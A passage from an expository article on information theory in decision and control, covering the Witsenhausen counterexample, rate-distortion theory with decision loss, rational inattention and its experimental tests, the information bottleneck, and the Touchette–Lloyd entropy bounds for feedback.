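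#### Why the steps slope

In the best rules known, the steps are not quite flat, and x₁ rises slightly with x₀ within each step. Suppose x₀ is a distance r from its level, and the first controller leaves a fraction b of this distance in place. If the second controller simply guesses the level, the cost is

k²(1 − b)²r² + b²r²,

which is lowest when b = k²/(1 + k²). For k = 0.2 this slope is about 0.04. Moving x₀ the last small part of the way to the level would cost more than the error it removes.

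The slope in this formula approaches 1 as k grows, which fits an explanation in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025). The paper covers cases where the first controller can make only small moves. Its simplest rule shifts x₀ towards zero by a fixed amount, regardless of the size of x₀. The action u₁ is then a step function of x₀, while x₁ rises with slope 1 except for a jump at zero. When large moves carry little penalty, it is better for x₁ to be a step function. Zhao and colleagues see the sloped steps in numerical solutions as a compromise between these two rules.

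They also proved that the reduction in the second controller's error per unit of average squared move grows without limit as the average squared move falls to zero. This is because a shift of size a towards zero adds a penalty proportional to a² but reduces the error by an amount roughly proportional to a. The fixed shift and the best linear rule both have this property, so the first controller can achieve it with a two-valued action instead of a continuous one.

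### How close the known rules are to optimal

None of these searches proves that 0.1669 is close to the lowest possible cost. Giving the second controller more information produces a lower bound, but if it learns x₀, the bound is only zero.

Limits on communication give a better one. Let p be the root-mean-square size of u₁, and let e be the root-mean-square final error. The second controller's action then differs from x₀ by at most p + e in root-mean-square terms. In the test case x₁ has a standard deviation of at most 5 + p, so y carries at most ½ log₂(1 + (5 + p)²) bits about x₀. Estimating x₀ with a root-mean-square error of p + e requires at least log₂(5/(p + e)) bits, so

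p + e ≥ 5/√(1 + (5 + p)²).

The lowest value of 0.04p² + e² that satisfies this inequality is about 0.028, a sixth of the best known cost.

Grover, Park and Sahai (2013) developed stronger bounds of this kind for problems in which the first controller sees a list of independent numbers instead of one. They proved that suitable rules come within a constant factor of the optimal cost for every k, s and list length. For a single number, the controller rounds x₀ to evenly spaced levels, or uses a linear rule where that is better. The ratio of the resulting cost to the lower bound never exceeded 8 in numerical calculations. For longer lists, a lattice (a regular grid of points in several dimensions) replaces the evenly spaced levels. In the limit of infinitely long lists, Grover, Wagner and Sahai determined the optimal cost per number to within a factor of 1.3.

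Long lists help because the controllers can use codes that spread information over many noisy readings. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2025), in *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder*, use such a code when the first controller sees the numbers one at a time and the second sees all its readings before acting. If the noise variance is 0.15 times that of x₀, the second controller's error can vanish when the first controller's average squared move is only 0.383 times the variance of x₀. The linear and two-level rules they compare with would have to cancel x₀ completely to remove the error. But removing all error isn't necessarily best. With the test case's k, s and noise, their method costs about 0.363 per number, more than twice the cost of the best stepped rules for a single number.

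For the scalar version of the problem, *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that solving approximations with finitely many readings and actions can bring the cost as close to optimal as desired. However, this requires exact solutions to the approximations, which the searches described above do not guarantee.

### When a linear rule is optimal

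Until 2026, no one knew exactly for which k and s a linear rule is optimal. Quanyan Zhu's *From Optimal Transport to Optimal Quantization* (2026) derived conditions that the best distribution of x₁ must meet and studied rules with finitely many levels. Zhu tested whether small changes to a Gaussian distribution of x₁ could lower the cost. Lu and Li point out that a linear rule can pass this test without being optimal, because a very different distribution may have a lower cost.

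Lu and Li then proved where the boundary lies. If s is at most ½, a linear rule is optimal for every positive k. If s is larger, a linear rule is optimal exactly when k is at least

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 with s²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. The boundary rises with s:

| Standard deviation of x₀ | Smallest k for which a linear rule is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 |
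| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| Very large | Close to 2 |

The test case, with k = 0.2, is far below the boundary. On or above it, the optimal pair is unique, apart from changes that have probability zero. Its α is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²s²)².

#### How the proof works

The first half of the proof shows when changing the rule for extreme values of x₀ lowers the cost. Suppose x₁/x₀ approaches α as x₀ grows, as it does for a linear rule. An optimal rule of this kind has a cost of about k²(1 − α)x₀² when x₀ is very large. The changed rule uses a large threshold T. The first controller moves every x₀ above T to the single value cT, where c is slightly more than 1, and the second controller treats any reading near cT as cT.

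Most values of x₀ above T are only just above it, so the new move costs about k²(c − 1)²T². This is a saving if (c − 1)² is less than 1 − α. The danger is that the second controller may see a reading near cT when x₀ is below T. Readings have a variance of about 1 + α²s², so as T grows such mistakes become negligible compared with the chance that x₀ exceeds T, provided c² is greater than α² + 1/s². A suitable c exists whenever

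√(α² + 1/s²) < 1 + √(1 − α).

In the test case, with α = 0.958, the left side is 0.98 and the right side is 1.20, so the linear rule cannot be optimal.

For the second half, Lu and Li return to the optimal transport form of the problem and compare the Gaussian distribution of x₁ produced by a linear rule with every other distribution. Any other distribution can make estimation easier, but producing it takes more control effort from the first controller. They bound the benefit using an inequality about how Gaussian noise smooths out differences between distributions. If α satisfies the equation above and the earlier inequality fails, the extra effort always outweighs the benefit, so there is no gap between the cases covered by the two halves.

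#### Conflicts with earlier simulations

The theorem contradicts some conclusions from simulations. Telsang and colleagues, citing Wu and Verdú, placed k = 1 and s = 1 in the region where linear rules are optimal. Their numerical solution seemed to confirm this because its cost was almost the same as the best linear rule's. But the boundary for s = 1 is k = 1.57, so the optimal rule at k = 1 is nonlinear. Lu and Li's searches improved on linear rules at only 39 of the 106 points they tested below the boundary. The gains at the other points may come from values of x₀ so rare that a numerical search misses them.

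Zhao and colleagues made the opposite mistake in their study of small moves. From simulations with s² = 10, they concluded that linear rules are never optimal at that value, whatever k is. According to the theorem, linear rules are optimal once k reaches 1.95. There the best linear rule shrinks x₀ by only about 0.2 per cent, so the differences in cost are too small for such simulations to show which rule is optimal.

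#### What the optimal rule looks like below the boundary

Lu and Li proved that, below the boundary, x₁/x₀ keeps varying between two different positive limits however large x₀ becomes. This rules out a staircase with finitely many flat steps, for which the ratio tends to 0, and one with infinitely many evenly spaced steps, for which it tends to 1. A staircase whose steps keep widening in proportion to x₀ remains possible.

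It also rules out any formula that combines finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Lu and Li express this with o-minimality, a concept from logic. In an o-minimal system, every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals, so a definable function cannot oscillate forever. No function definable in any such system can be an optimal rule for the first controller below the boundary.

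This applies only to exactly optimal rules. Simple stepped rules may still come very close to optimal, because they can differ from an optimal rule mainly at values of x₀ that almost never occur. The theorem doesn't give the optimal rule or its cost below the boundary. In the test case, the bounds above put the optimal cost between 0.028 and 0.1669.

### Longer chains of controllers

Zhu and Başar extend the problem to any number of controllers acting in sequence. The first sees x₀ exactly, and each later one sees a noisy reading of the state its predecessor left, but none of the earlier readings. A controller in the middle must therefore interpret one signal and send another with the same action. Zhu and Başar proved that an optimal set of rules exists for a chain of any length.

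They then calculated the lowest cost when every controller except the last must use a linear rule. With three controllers and the test case's k, s and noise, they found three local minima. In the first, the first controller removes almost all of the state, and in the second, the first two controllers leave it almost unchanged. Both cost 0.958. In the third, the first controller roughly halves the state and the second subtracts three-quarters of its reading, for a cost of 0.901. The third minimum is the lowest only if s is between about 4.7 and 5.3. Outside this range, the best linear rules switch abruptly to one of the other two minima.

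Linear rules are far from optimal in this chain as well. If the second controller does nothing, the first and third face the original two-controller problem and can use its stepped rules, which give a cost of about 0.167.

### Why a posterior over the system is not enough

The second controller's best action depends only on its posterior for x₁, which it can't calculate without knowing the first controller's rule. With the same noise distribution and a reading of y = 4, its best estimate of x₁ is 3.83 if the first controller uses the linear rule with α = 0.958, and 5.00 if it uses the sign rule.

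The first controller knows the system's initial state x₀ exactly, but this does not tell it what to do. If x₀ is 1 and both controllers have agreed on the sign rule, the first controller should move the state from 1 to 5, at a control cost of 0.64, even though this takes it further from zero. If it left the state at 1, the second controller would usually guess about 5 and sometimes about −5, with an average squared error of about 17.

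Because the two controllers share no data, the imaginary coordinator from the previous section would have to plan both rules in advance. It would need to track the distribution of x₁ that the first rule produces. If the first rule has to be linear, the variance of x₁ is a sufficient summary. If the rule can be nonlinear, the shape of the distribution matters too. Leaving x₀ alone and moving it to ±5 both give x₁ a variance of 25, but the second controller's expected squared error is 0.96 in the first case and 0.00002 in the second.

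## The fewest bits for a given decision loss

The number of bits a sensor carries is a poor guide to its usefulness, because some of those bits may concern distinctions that do not affect the payoff. One can instead fix a tolerable decision loss and ask how few bits about the state an agent needs to stay within it. Claude Shannon's 1959 rate-distortion theory, a theory of compression that allows errors, gives this minimum when decision loss is the measure of error.

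### The rate-distortion function

Let d(s, a) be the loss from action a in state s, meaning how much less it pays than the best action in that state. A rule gives the probability q(a | s) of each action in each state. The rate-distortion function is the least mutual information between state and action among all rules with an expected loss of at most D:

R(D) = min I(S; A) subject to Σ P(s) q(a | s) d(s, a) ≤ D.

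Engineers call loss "distortion" and usually measure it by how far a reconstructed picture or sound is from the original. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, uses lost payoff instead, since the agent does not need to reconstruct anything, and calls the result a rate-regret problem.

The definition includes only states and actions, not signals. Matějka and McKay explain why this is enough in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. If two different signals lead to the same action, merging them saves bits and leaves the payoff unchanged. An agent who wants to save bits therefore needs only one signal per action, and the signal can be the name of the action.

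Suppose two states are equally likely, and a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one nothing. The loss is then the error rate. By Fano's inequality, a guess that is wrong with probability D requires at least 1 − h(D) bits, where h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability D. A guess that is wrong equally often in both states requires exactly this many:

| Error rate | Bits needed |
|---|---|
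| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

Sensor A from the section on bits carries the minimum number of bits for its error rate of 0.1. Sensor B, which is blank 40 per cent of the time, carries 0.6 bits, more than twice the minimum for its error rate of 0.2.

R(D) never rises as D grows. It is also convex, because averaging the action probabilities of two rules gives the average of their losses and at most the average of their mutual information. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which models a consumer as a channel with a limited rate, calls these two properties "the whole economics of being a finite channel". The curve reaches zero at the loss of the best fixed action.

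When the state is a normal variable with variance σ² and the loss is squared error, R(D) is ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each further bit divides the loss by four. With several independent variables, the best plan assigns bits to the variables with the largest variances first. If the variances are 16, 4 and 1, a single bit should go to the first variable, reducing its error to 4. With three bits, two should go to the first and one to the second, which leaves each variable with an error of 1.

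#### When the number of states grows

A richer environment does not always require more bits. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) studies organisms that must track which of N equally likely states they are in, where confusing one state with another causes a randomly drawn loss. If the organism tolerates an average loss of D, any state whose confusion with the true one causes a loss below D can stand in for it. The number of these states grows in proportion to N, so the number of bits levels off. When losses follow an exponential distribution and the organism tolerates 1 per cent of the average loss from random guessing, 6.6 bits are enough however large N becomes.

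But if every confusion costs at least some minimum, and the organism must keep its average cost below that minimum, then no state can harmlessly stand in for another and the number of bits needed grows in proportion to log N. Marzen and DeDeo infer that evolution in increasingly complex environments should push organisms towards the threshold between the two cases. This assumes that the costs of errors and of information add up.

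### The best rule at a given price

Because the curve is convex, one can trace it by charging the agent a price λ for information and maximizing

Σ P(s) q(a | s) u(a, s) − λ I(S; A).

For convenience, we measure information here in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the price per nat is 1.44 times the price per bit.

To find the best rule, write the mutual information as the average of ln(q(a | s)/r(a)), where r(a) is the overall frequency of action a. Any other distribution in place of r would make this average larger, so the agent can maximize over q and r together. For a fixed r, let

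Z(s) = Σₐ r(a) e^(u(a, s)/λ).

In state s, the payoff minus the cost of information then equals λ ln Z(s), minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's action probabilities from

q(a | s) = r(a) e^(u(a, s)/λ) / Z(s).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so this formula gives the best rule. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to the action's overall frequency times an exponential of its payoff.

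In the guessing problem, each action is chosen half the time, so the odds of a correct guess are e^(1/λ) to 1. An error rate of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and a weight on information of 0.5 per bit. An error rate of 0.1 corresponds to a weight of about 0.32 per bit.

In general, the frequencies r(a) are also unknown. Matějka and McKay show that the optimal frequencies maximize the average of ln Z(s) over the states. This average is concave in the frequencies, so every local maximum is a global maximum. At the maximum, the average of e^(u(a, s)/λ)/Z(s) over the states is 1 for every action the agent uses and at most 1 for the others.

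#### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the frequencies by repeating two steps. It computes q from the current r using the formula above, then replaces r with the overall frequencies that q produces. Neither step can lower the objective. According to *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* (Peng, Genewein and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm reaches the global optimum if the starting frequencies are positive for the same actions as in the solution. A frequency that starts at zero stays at zero, so starting with all frequencies positive is safest.

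Suppose each bit counts as 0.5 units of loss in the guessing problem, and the algorithm starts with a frequency of 0.9 for the first action. The first round gives this action probability 0.97 in the state where it is correct and 0.69 in the other, so its new frequency is 0.83. The next rounds give 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62, and the frequency converges to 0.5. Near the solution, each round reduces the error to 64 per cent of its previous value.

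Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) argue in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems* that the number of rounds needed to converge grows without limit near the points where the number of actions in use changes.

### Adding a safe action

We now add a third action that pays 0.7 in both states. Matějka and McKay's traveller example includes this case, with a train whose payoff is known and two buses, exactly one of which is fast. The traveller does not know which bus is fast.

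Let x = e^(1/λ). By symmetry, the two guesses have the same frequency. If g is their combined frequency, Z(s) is the same in both states:

Z = g (1 + x)/2 + (1 − g) x^0.7.

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so the agent should put all the weight on the larger one. The two numbers are equal when x is about 6.06, which corresponds to a price of 0.555 per nat, or 0.385 per bit. Below that price the agent always guesses, and above it the agent always plays safe and acquires no information.

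The amount of information therefore jumps at the threshold. Just below it, the agent acquires 0.41 bits and guesses right 86 per cent of the time. This raises the payoff from 0.7 to 0.858 but costs 0.158, so the agent only just breaks even. Acquiring a little information, say 0.1 bits, is never best, because such weak evidence does not justify giving up the safe payoff.

The jump appears as a straight segment in the rate-distortion curve:

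| Expected loss | Bits without the safe action | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.14 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 0.22 | 0.240 | 0.208 |
| 0.30 | 0.119 | 0 |

The agent can reach a loss of 0.22 by tossing a biased coin, independent of the state, to decide whether to take the safe action or to obtain 0.41 bits of information and guess. *Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion* (2022) explains such segments as a switch between two sets of actions, neither of which contains the other.

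*A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions* (2022) computes the curve for the same three actions when one state has probability 0.6. The straight segment runs from a loss of about 0.14 to about 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.3, the agent uses only the safe action and the guess for the likelier state. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm cannot trace the segment, because it returns one point for each slope and every point on the segment has the same slope. *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions* (2023) solves this by fixing the loss and adjusting the slope during the computation.

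### One decision and many

The figure of 0.278 bits per decision is a limit for many independent decisions of the same kind coded together, since a fraction of a binary digit cannot be sent on its own. For 1,000 guesses, one can prepare a list of somewhat more than 2²⁷⁸ sequences of guesses, chosen so that almost every sequence of 1,000 states differs from some entry in about 200 places. Someone who knows the states then sends only the position of a suitable entry. Shannon proved that the number of bits per decision can come arbitrarily close to R(D) but cannot stay below it.

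A single decision needs more bits. Suppose the sender and the agent share random numbers that do not depend on the state. For any given value of these numbers, either the message depends on the state, which takes one bit, or the agent guesses blindly and is wrong half the time. An error rate of 0.2 therefore requires a message at least 60 per cent of the time, or 0.6 bits on average. The sender can achieve this by using the shared random numbers to send the state 60 per cent of the time, which gives the agent exactly what sensor B would. Sensor B thus uses more bits than necessary when many decisions are coded together, but is optimal for a single decision.

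Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, generalize this kind of calculation. For each action a, let w(ℓ) be the probability of the states in which a is at least ℓ times as likely as it is overall. Functional information is the average over actions of

−∫ w(ℓ) log₂ w(ℓ) dℓ.

In the example, a guess is 1.6 times as likely as usual in one state and 0.4 times as likely in the other. So w is 1 up to 0.4 and ½ from 0.4 to 1.6, and the functional information is 1.2 × ½ = 0.6 bits.

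Flamich and colleagues proved that minimizing functional information instead of mutual information for a given loss gives a result within 2.45 bits of the least possible entropy of the action. This holds for a single decision of any kind, without shared random numbers. For the guess, the least entropy is 0.88 bits, achieved by a rule that is always right in one state and wrong 40 per cent of the time in the other. The 2.45-bit margin makes the result of little use for a decision that one bit can settle, but it matters less for larger decisions. For n decisions coded together, the margin per decision is 2.45/n bits.

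Other bounds use mutual information directly. Li and El Gamal showed in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) that with shared random numbers, an action that has I bits of mutual information with the state needs at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 4 bits. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, reduced this to

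I + log₂(I + 2) + 1.

Li also found the best possible constant for large I among bounds that depend only on I. These bounds are for the entropy of the message, and coding it in whole bits can add as much as one bit to the average length. For 1,000 guesses with an error rate of 0.2, I is 278 bits and the message averages fewer than 289 bits.

In the method behind both bounds, the sender and the agent share a random list of candidate actions, drawn according to their overall probabilities, and an increasing random sequence of times, one for each candidate. The sender divides each candidate's time by the ratio of that action's intended probability in the actual state to its overall probability, then sends the position of the smallest result. The agent takes the action at that position. This gives each action exactly its intended probability in each state, and the message is short because the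 position is usually near the top of the list.

The theory also covers a limit on the chance that the loss exceeds a chosen level. As *Pointwise Redundancy in One-Shot Lossy Compression via Poisson Functional Representation* (2024) notes, one can count every loss above that level as 1 and all others as 0. *Subjective Distortion* (2026) extends the theory by letting each payoff depend on the previous action as well as the current one, so the decisions are no longer separate.

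#### Counting memory states

A memory with K possible contents has a capacity of log₂ K bits, even if some of those contents rarely occur. Suppose a machine is fine 99 per cent of the time and otherwise has one of 1,000 equally likely faults, each with its own repair. A memory that always leads to the right action needs 1,001 possible contents, or about 10 bits. The entropy of the right action is only 0.18 bits, so a log for thousands of such machines could be about 55 times shorter than one that reserves 10 bits for each.

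*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) measures an AI agent's memory by the number of states it can hold. The problem is to find the smallest possible worst-case loss when the agent must sort its histories into K memory states. Counting states suits a device with fixed storage and one decision to make, while mutual information suits many decisions whose records can be encoded together.

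### Rational inattention

The curve can also be read in the other direction, to find what a given number of bits is worth. In the 1960s the physicist Ruslan Stratonovich defined the value of information as the highest expected payoff attainable with at most R bits about the state, minus the highest attainable with none. In the guessing problem, 0.278 bits are worth 0.3 and a full bit 0.5. When the safe action is available, a full bit is worth only 0.3.

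Christopher Sims brought the same trade-off into economics as rational inattention. In his models, people can learn anything about the economy but can process only a limited amount of information. Matějka and McKay apply the idea to choices among separate options. They justify the entropy cost by imagining an agent who pays for each yes-or-no question, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy. The coding results above show that this proportionality is accurate only when many choices are handled together.

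If the agent has no prior reason to prefer any option, all the frequencies r(a) are equal, and the best rule becomes the multinomial logit formula, which economists have long used to model consumer demand. The usual derivation adds random noise with a particular distribution to each option's payoff. In Matějka and McKay's derivation, the randomness comes from the agent's decision not to learn more.

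The two theories make different predictions when an option is duplicated. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a bus or a train, and the bus company adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The standard logit formula gives each of the three options a probability of ⅓. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are equivalent treats them as one option, so the train keeps its probability of ½.

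Recent work extends this model. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) derives the main results from optimal transport with an entropy term, which also covers continuous choices. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, considers people who are unsure which option has which characteristics, and finds that if options are costly to identify, choices shift towards the most common characteristics. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) develops a way to estimate the price of information from observed choices.

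#### Experimental tests

In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) derived a test of whether people weigh the benefits of information against its cost, whatever that is. Dean and Neligh (2018) used such tests in four experiments in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. They could count the balls for as long as they liked.

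In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, there were either 49 or 51 red balls. Participants could take a sure payoff or a bet that was slightly better than the sure payoff if there were 51 and worse if there were 49. Few thought the difference was worth counting the balls for, and when there were 51 red balls they chose the bet only 28 per cent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid a lot with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made counting worthwhile, and the share choosing the original bet when there were 51 red balls rose to 56 per cent. If people gathered the same information whatever their options, adding an option could not make an existing one more popular.

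A second experiment varied the reward for a correct guess. Accuracy rose with the reward, and 81 per cent of the 52 participants showed no significant departure from the general theory. The entropy cost fit the data much worse, because it implies that the logarithm of the odds of a correct guess is proportional to the reward. Average accuracy was 67 per cent for the smallest reward, so a reward 19 times as large should have almost eliminated errors, but average accuracy rose only to 75 per cent.

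If people have different information costs, their average response can be weak even when each of them follows the entropy model. But comparisons within individuals also suggest a weaker response than the model predicts. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 of 221 comparisons and too fast in 8.

The entropy cost also implies that a change in the prior should leave the agent's possible posteriors unchanged, as long as the agent still learns. At a price of 0.5 per bit, an agent in the guessing problem ends up with a posterior of 0.2 or 0.8. If the prior moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent should reach the same two posteriors, but in different proportions. If it moves to 0.85, the agent should learn nothing. Dean and Neligh found partial support for this. Only one of six comparisons of posteriors showed a significant difference, but most of the participants who should have stopped learning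 did not.

In the last experiment, the number of red balls could take up to 20 values around 50, and participants had to say which side of the middle it was on. With an entropy cost, errors should be equally common for all numbers on the same side, because their payoffs are the same. But each additional ball away from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about three percentage points.

#### Other costs of information

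This last result points to a basic problem with mutual information as a cost. It does not depend on how similar the states are, so telling 50 balls from 51 costs as much as telling 50 from 90 if the probabilities are the same. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) reviews several alternatives. Hébert and Woodford group states into neighbourhoods, which can make similar states more costly to tell apart. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between pairs of states, weighting each pair by how hard it is to distinguish.

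The second of these costs also treats repeated readings differently. Under the entropy cost, a second independent reading from sensor A costs 0.211 times the price per bit, compared with 0.531 times for the first. Under the weighted divergences, every reading costs the same, which is more plausible for a laboratory that pays for each test.

Some behaviour also contradicts a wider class of costs, those that depend only on the average change in some convex function of the posterior. For example, in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), some participants spent substantial time studying a grid and then followed a belief that came from elsewhere. This could be rational if the cost of information rises the longer one looks.

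The case for entropy is mainly theoretical. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) derives mutual information from requirements on how to score forecasts. This shows which principles lead to the formula, but not that people's attention follows them. The experiments suggest that people limit how much information they take in, but that the effort this takes is not proportional to mutual information.

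### Bounded rationality and habits

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun derived the same equations from a theory of limited computation, in an argument that Peng and colleagues summarize. An agent starts with a default distribution over actions, like a habit, and is penalized for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action distribution in each state and the default. If the agent can also choose the default, the best choice is its action distribution averaged over states, and the expected divergence is then the mutual information between state and action.

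A fixed default can reduce the agent's payoff net of information costs. Suppose the agent's default in the guessing problem is to choose the first action 90 per cent of the time, and the price is again 0.5 per bit. The agent will choose correctly 97 per cent of the time when the first action is correct, but only 31 per cent when it is not. Its payoff minus the cost of information is 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the best default.

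Peng and colleagues also penalize information use in perception and in action separately. In their example, an animal meets others of various sizes. Large ones are predators, and it should flee them all. Small ones each require a different hunting method, while one method works for all the medium-sized ones. An efficient animal therefore uses its perceptual bits to tell small animals apart, and uses few or none to distinguish among large ones.

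*An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (Futrell, 2020) collects arguments for using mutual information to measure how much computation a decision takes. One is that an agent could find its action by drawing candidates from the default distribution and rejecting unsuitable ones, which takes longer when the mutual information is higher. Another is Hick's law, the observation that the time people take to choose among n options grows with log n. But mutual information measures only how strongly the action depends on the state, not how hard it is to work out the right action. Deciding whether a large number is prime takes at most one bit by this measure, as does deciding whether it is even, although testing for primality takes much more computation.

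### Choosing what to learn

An agent that learns by trial and error can use the rate-distortion function to decide what is worth learning. Suppose there are 1,000 options whose average payoffs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Identifying the best option takes 10 bits, while identifying the first one with an average payoff above 0.9 takes 4.7 bits and lowers the expected payoff by 0.05. With a million options, identifying the best takes 20 bits, but identifying the first above 0.9 still takes 4.7.

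*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) builds a rate-distortion function for such problems, where the rate is the least new information the agent must gather to reach a satisfactory decision. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent use this trade-off to choose its learning target. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) instead fixes the number of bits and looks for the target with the smallest expected shortfall.

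The same approach works when the environment keeps changing. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) models an observer who knows the environment and sends messages to a decision-maker. To transmit the best action in every period, the observer needs a rate equal to the entropy of the best action given the earlier best actions. If the better of two options changes with probability 0.01 per period, this rate is 0.08 bits per period. Tolerating some loss lowers it. The rate indicates how much there is to learn but not how long learning takes, because a real learner has no such observer and may need many trials to gain one bit.

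In all these cases, the agent's actions do not change the state. When actions do change the state, the loss must also include their effect on later losses, as *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) explains.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a related method, the information bottleneck, for cases where nobody has specified a payoff. One chooses a variable Y that matters and looks for a summary T of the data X that minimizes

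I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

The summary should keep few bits about the data but many about Y, and β sets the relative weight of the two. The solution has the same exponential form as before. The loss from giving a record x the label t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts of Y based on x and on t. The bottleneck is therefore the rate-distortion problem of a forecaster with logarithmic loss. In practice it is harder to solve, because the forecast for each label depends on which records share it, and the usual algorithm can stop at a local optimum.

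For other decisions, the bottleneck can keep the wrong distinctions. Suppose four equally likely records put the chance that a machine is fine at 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95, and the summary can have only two labels. The best summary for guessing whether the machine is fine separates the two lower records from the two higher ones, and the guess is then right 75 per cent of the time. This summary has 0.19 bits of mutual information with the machine's state. Giving the 0.05 record its own label and merging the other three raises the mutual information to 0.23 bits and keeps fewer bits about the data. The bottleneck therefore favours this second summary, but a guess based on it is right only 72.5 per cent of the time.

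Y can also leave out something the payoff depends on. In an example of Walsh's, an agent is 90 per cent confident in each of two reports, but one comes from a reliable source and the other from a doubtful one. Acting on the reliable report pays 0.50 and acting on the doubtful one loses 0.10, while checking either first pays 0.35. If Y is whether the report is true, both reports lead to the same forecast, so the bottleneck merges them without losing any information about Y. The agent can then no longer distinguish them, and its best option is to check every report. If the two kinds are equally common, this loses 0.075 per decision compared with acting on the reliable reports and checking the others.

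## Information rates in feedback control

A controller acts to change the state, whereas the agent's actions in the last section did not affect it. In an unstable system, uncertainty about the state grows at every step, so the controller needs a steady supply of new information.

### How much entropy feedback can remove

Let X be the system's state before an action, C the controller's choice and X′ the state afterwards. In open-loop control, C is independent of X, as when a timer switches on the heating at six. In feedback control, C depends on X. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

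H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δ + I(X; C),

where Δ is the largest reduction in entropy that open-loop control can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the state therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond Δ.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004) gave a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Given the choice c, the state has the distribution P(x | c), and the controller applies a single action to it, just as an open-loop controller would. This lowers the entropy by at most Δ, so on average H(X′ | C) is at least H(X | C) − Δ. Conditioning on C cannot raise the average entropy of X′, so H(X′) is also at least H(X | C) − Δ. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound. Δ has to cover every starting distribution because P(x | c) can be very different from P(x).

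Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller meant to set it to 0 can only flip it or leave it alone. Either action permutes the two states, so Δ is zero. A controller that measures the bit without error can flip every 1, which uses one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. With sensor A from the section on bits, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the controller has 0.531 bits of information. The final bit is then 1 with probability 0.1 and has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the entropy reduction is 0.531 bits, again equal to the information.

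A sensor can also provide information that the controller can't use to lower the entropy. If the bit starts as 0 with probability 0.9, sensor A still provides 0.211 bits, but they don't help. After a reading of 1, the two states are equally likely, so flipping makes no difference. After a reading of 0, the controller should do what it would have done without the reading. A controller that can reset the bit to 0, however, needs no information, and Δ is then one bit.

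With continuous states, the control rule matters as well. Suppose X is normal with variance 1, and the controller reads it with independent normal noise of variance 1, so the reading provides half a bit of information about X. If the controller subtracts the whole reading from the state, only the noise remains, and its variance is also 1, so the entropy does not fall. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance falls to ½ and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the bound allows.

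### Why the bound concerns entropy and not payoff

Entropy measures how concentrated the final state is, not how good it is. A thermostat that holds a room at exactly 40 degrees reduces entropy as much as one that holds it at exactly 20. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that other tasks call for other criteria, and that someone mixing a system would try to increase its entropy. No similar bound can hold for payoffs in general, because the value of a bit depends on the decision, as the section on bits showed.

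More information does not always bring a higher payoff over many steps either. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2010), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, studied a creature searching for food as the food moves randomly around a ring. One strategy chose each position to minimise uncertainty about the food's location, another went to the most likely location, and a third combined the two. The first strategy always yielded the most information on average, but it yielded the most food only when the food's movement was least predictable. The combined strategy did best when the movement was most predictable, and going to the most likely location did best in between.

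The December 2025 LessWrong essay *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses the bound in the other direction. If a controller lowers a system's entropy by more than Δ, the mutual information between its actions and the system's initial state must be at least the excess. The essay compares earplugs, which reduce noise without any information about it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which must detect the sound to cancel it.

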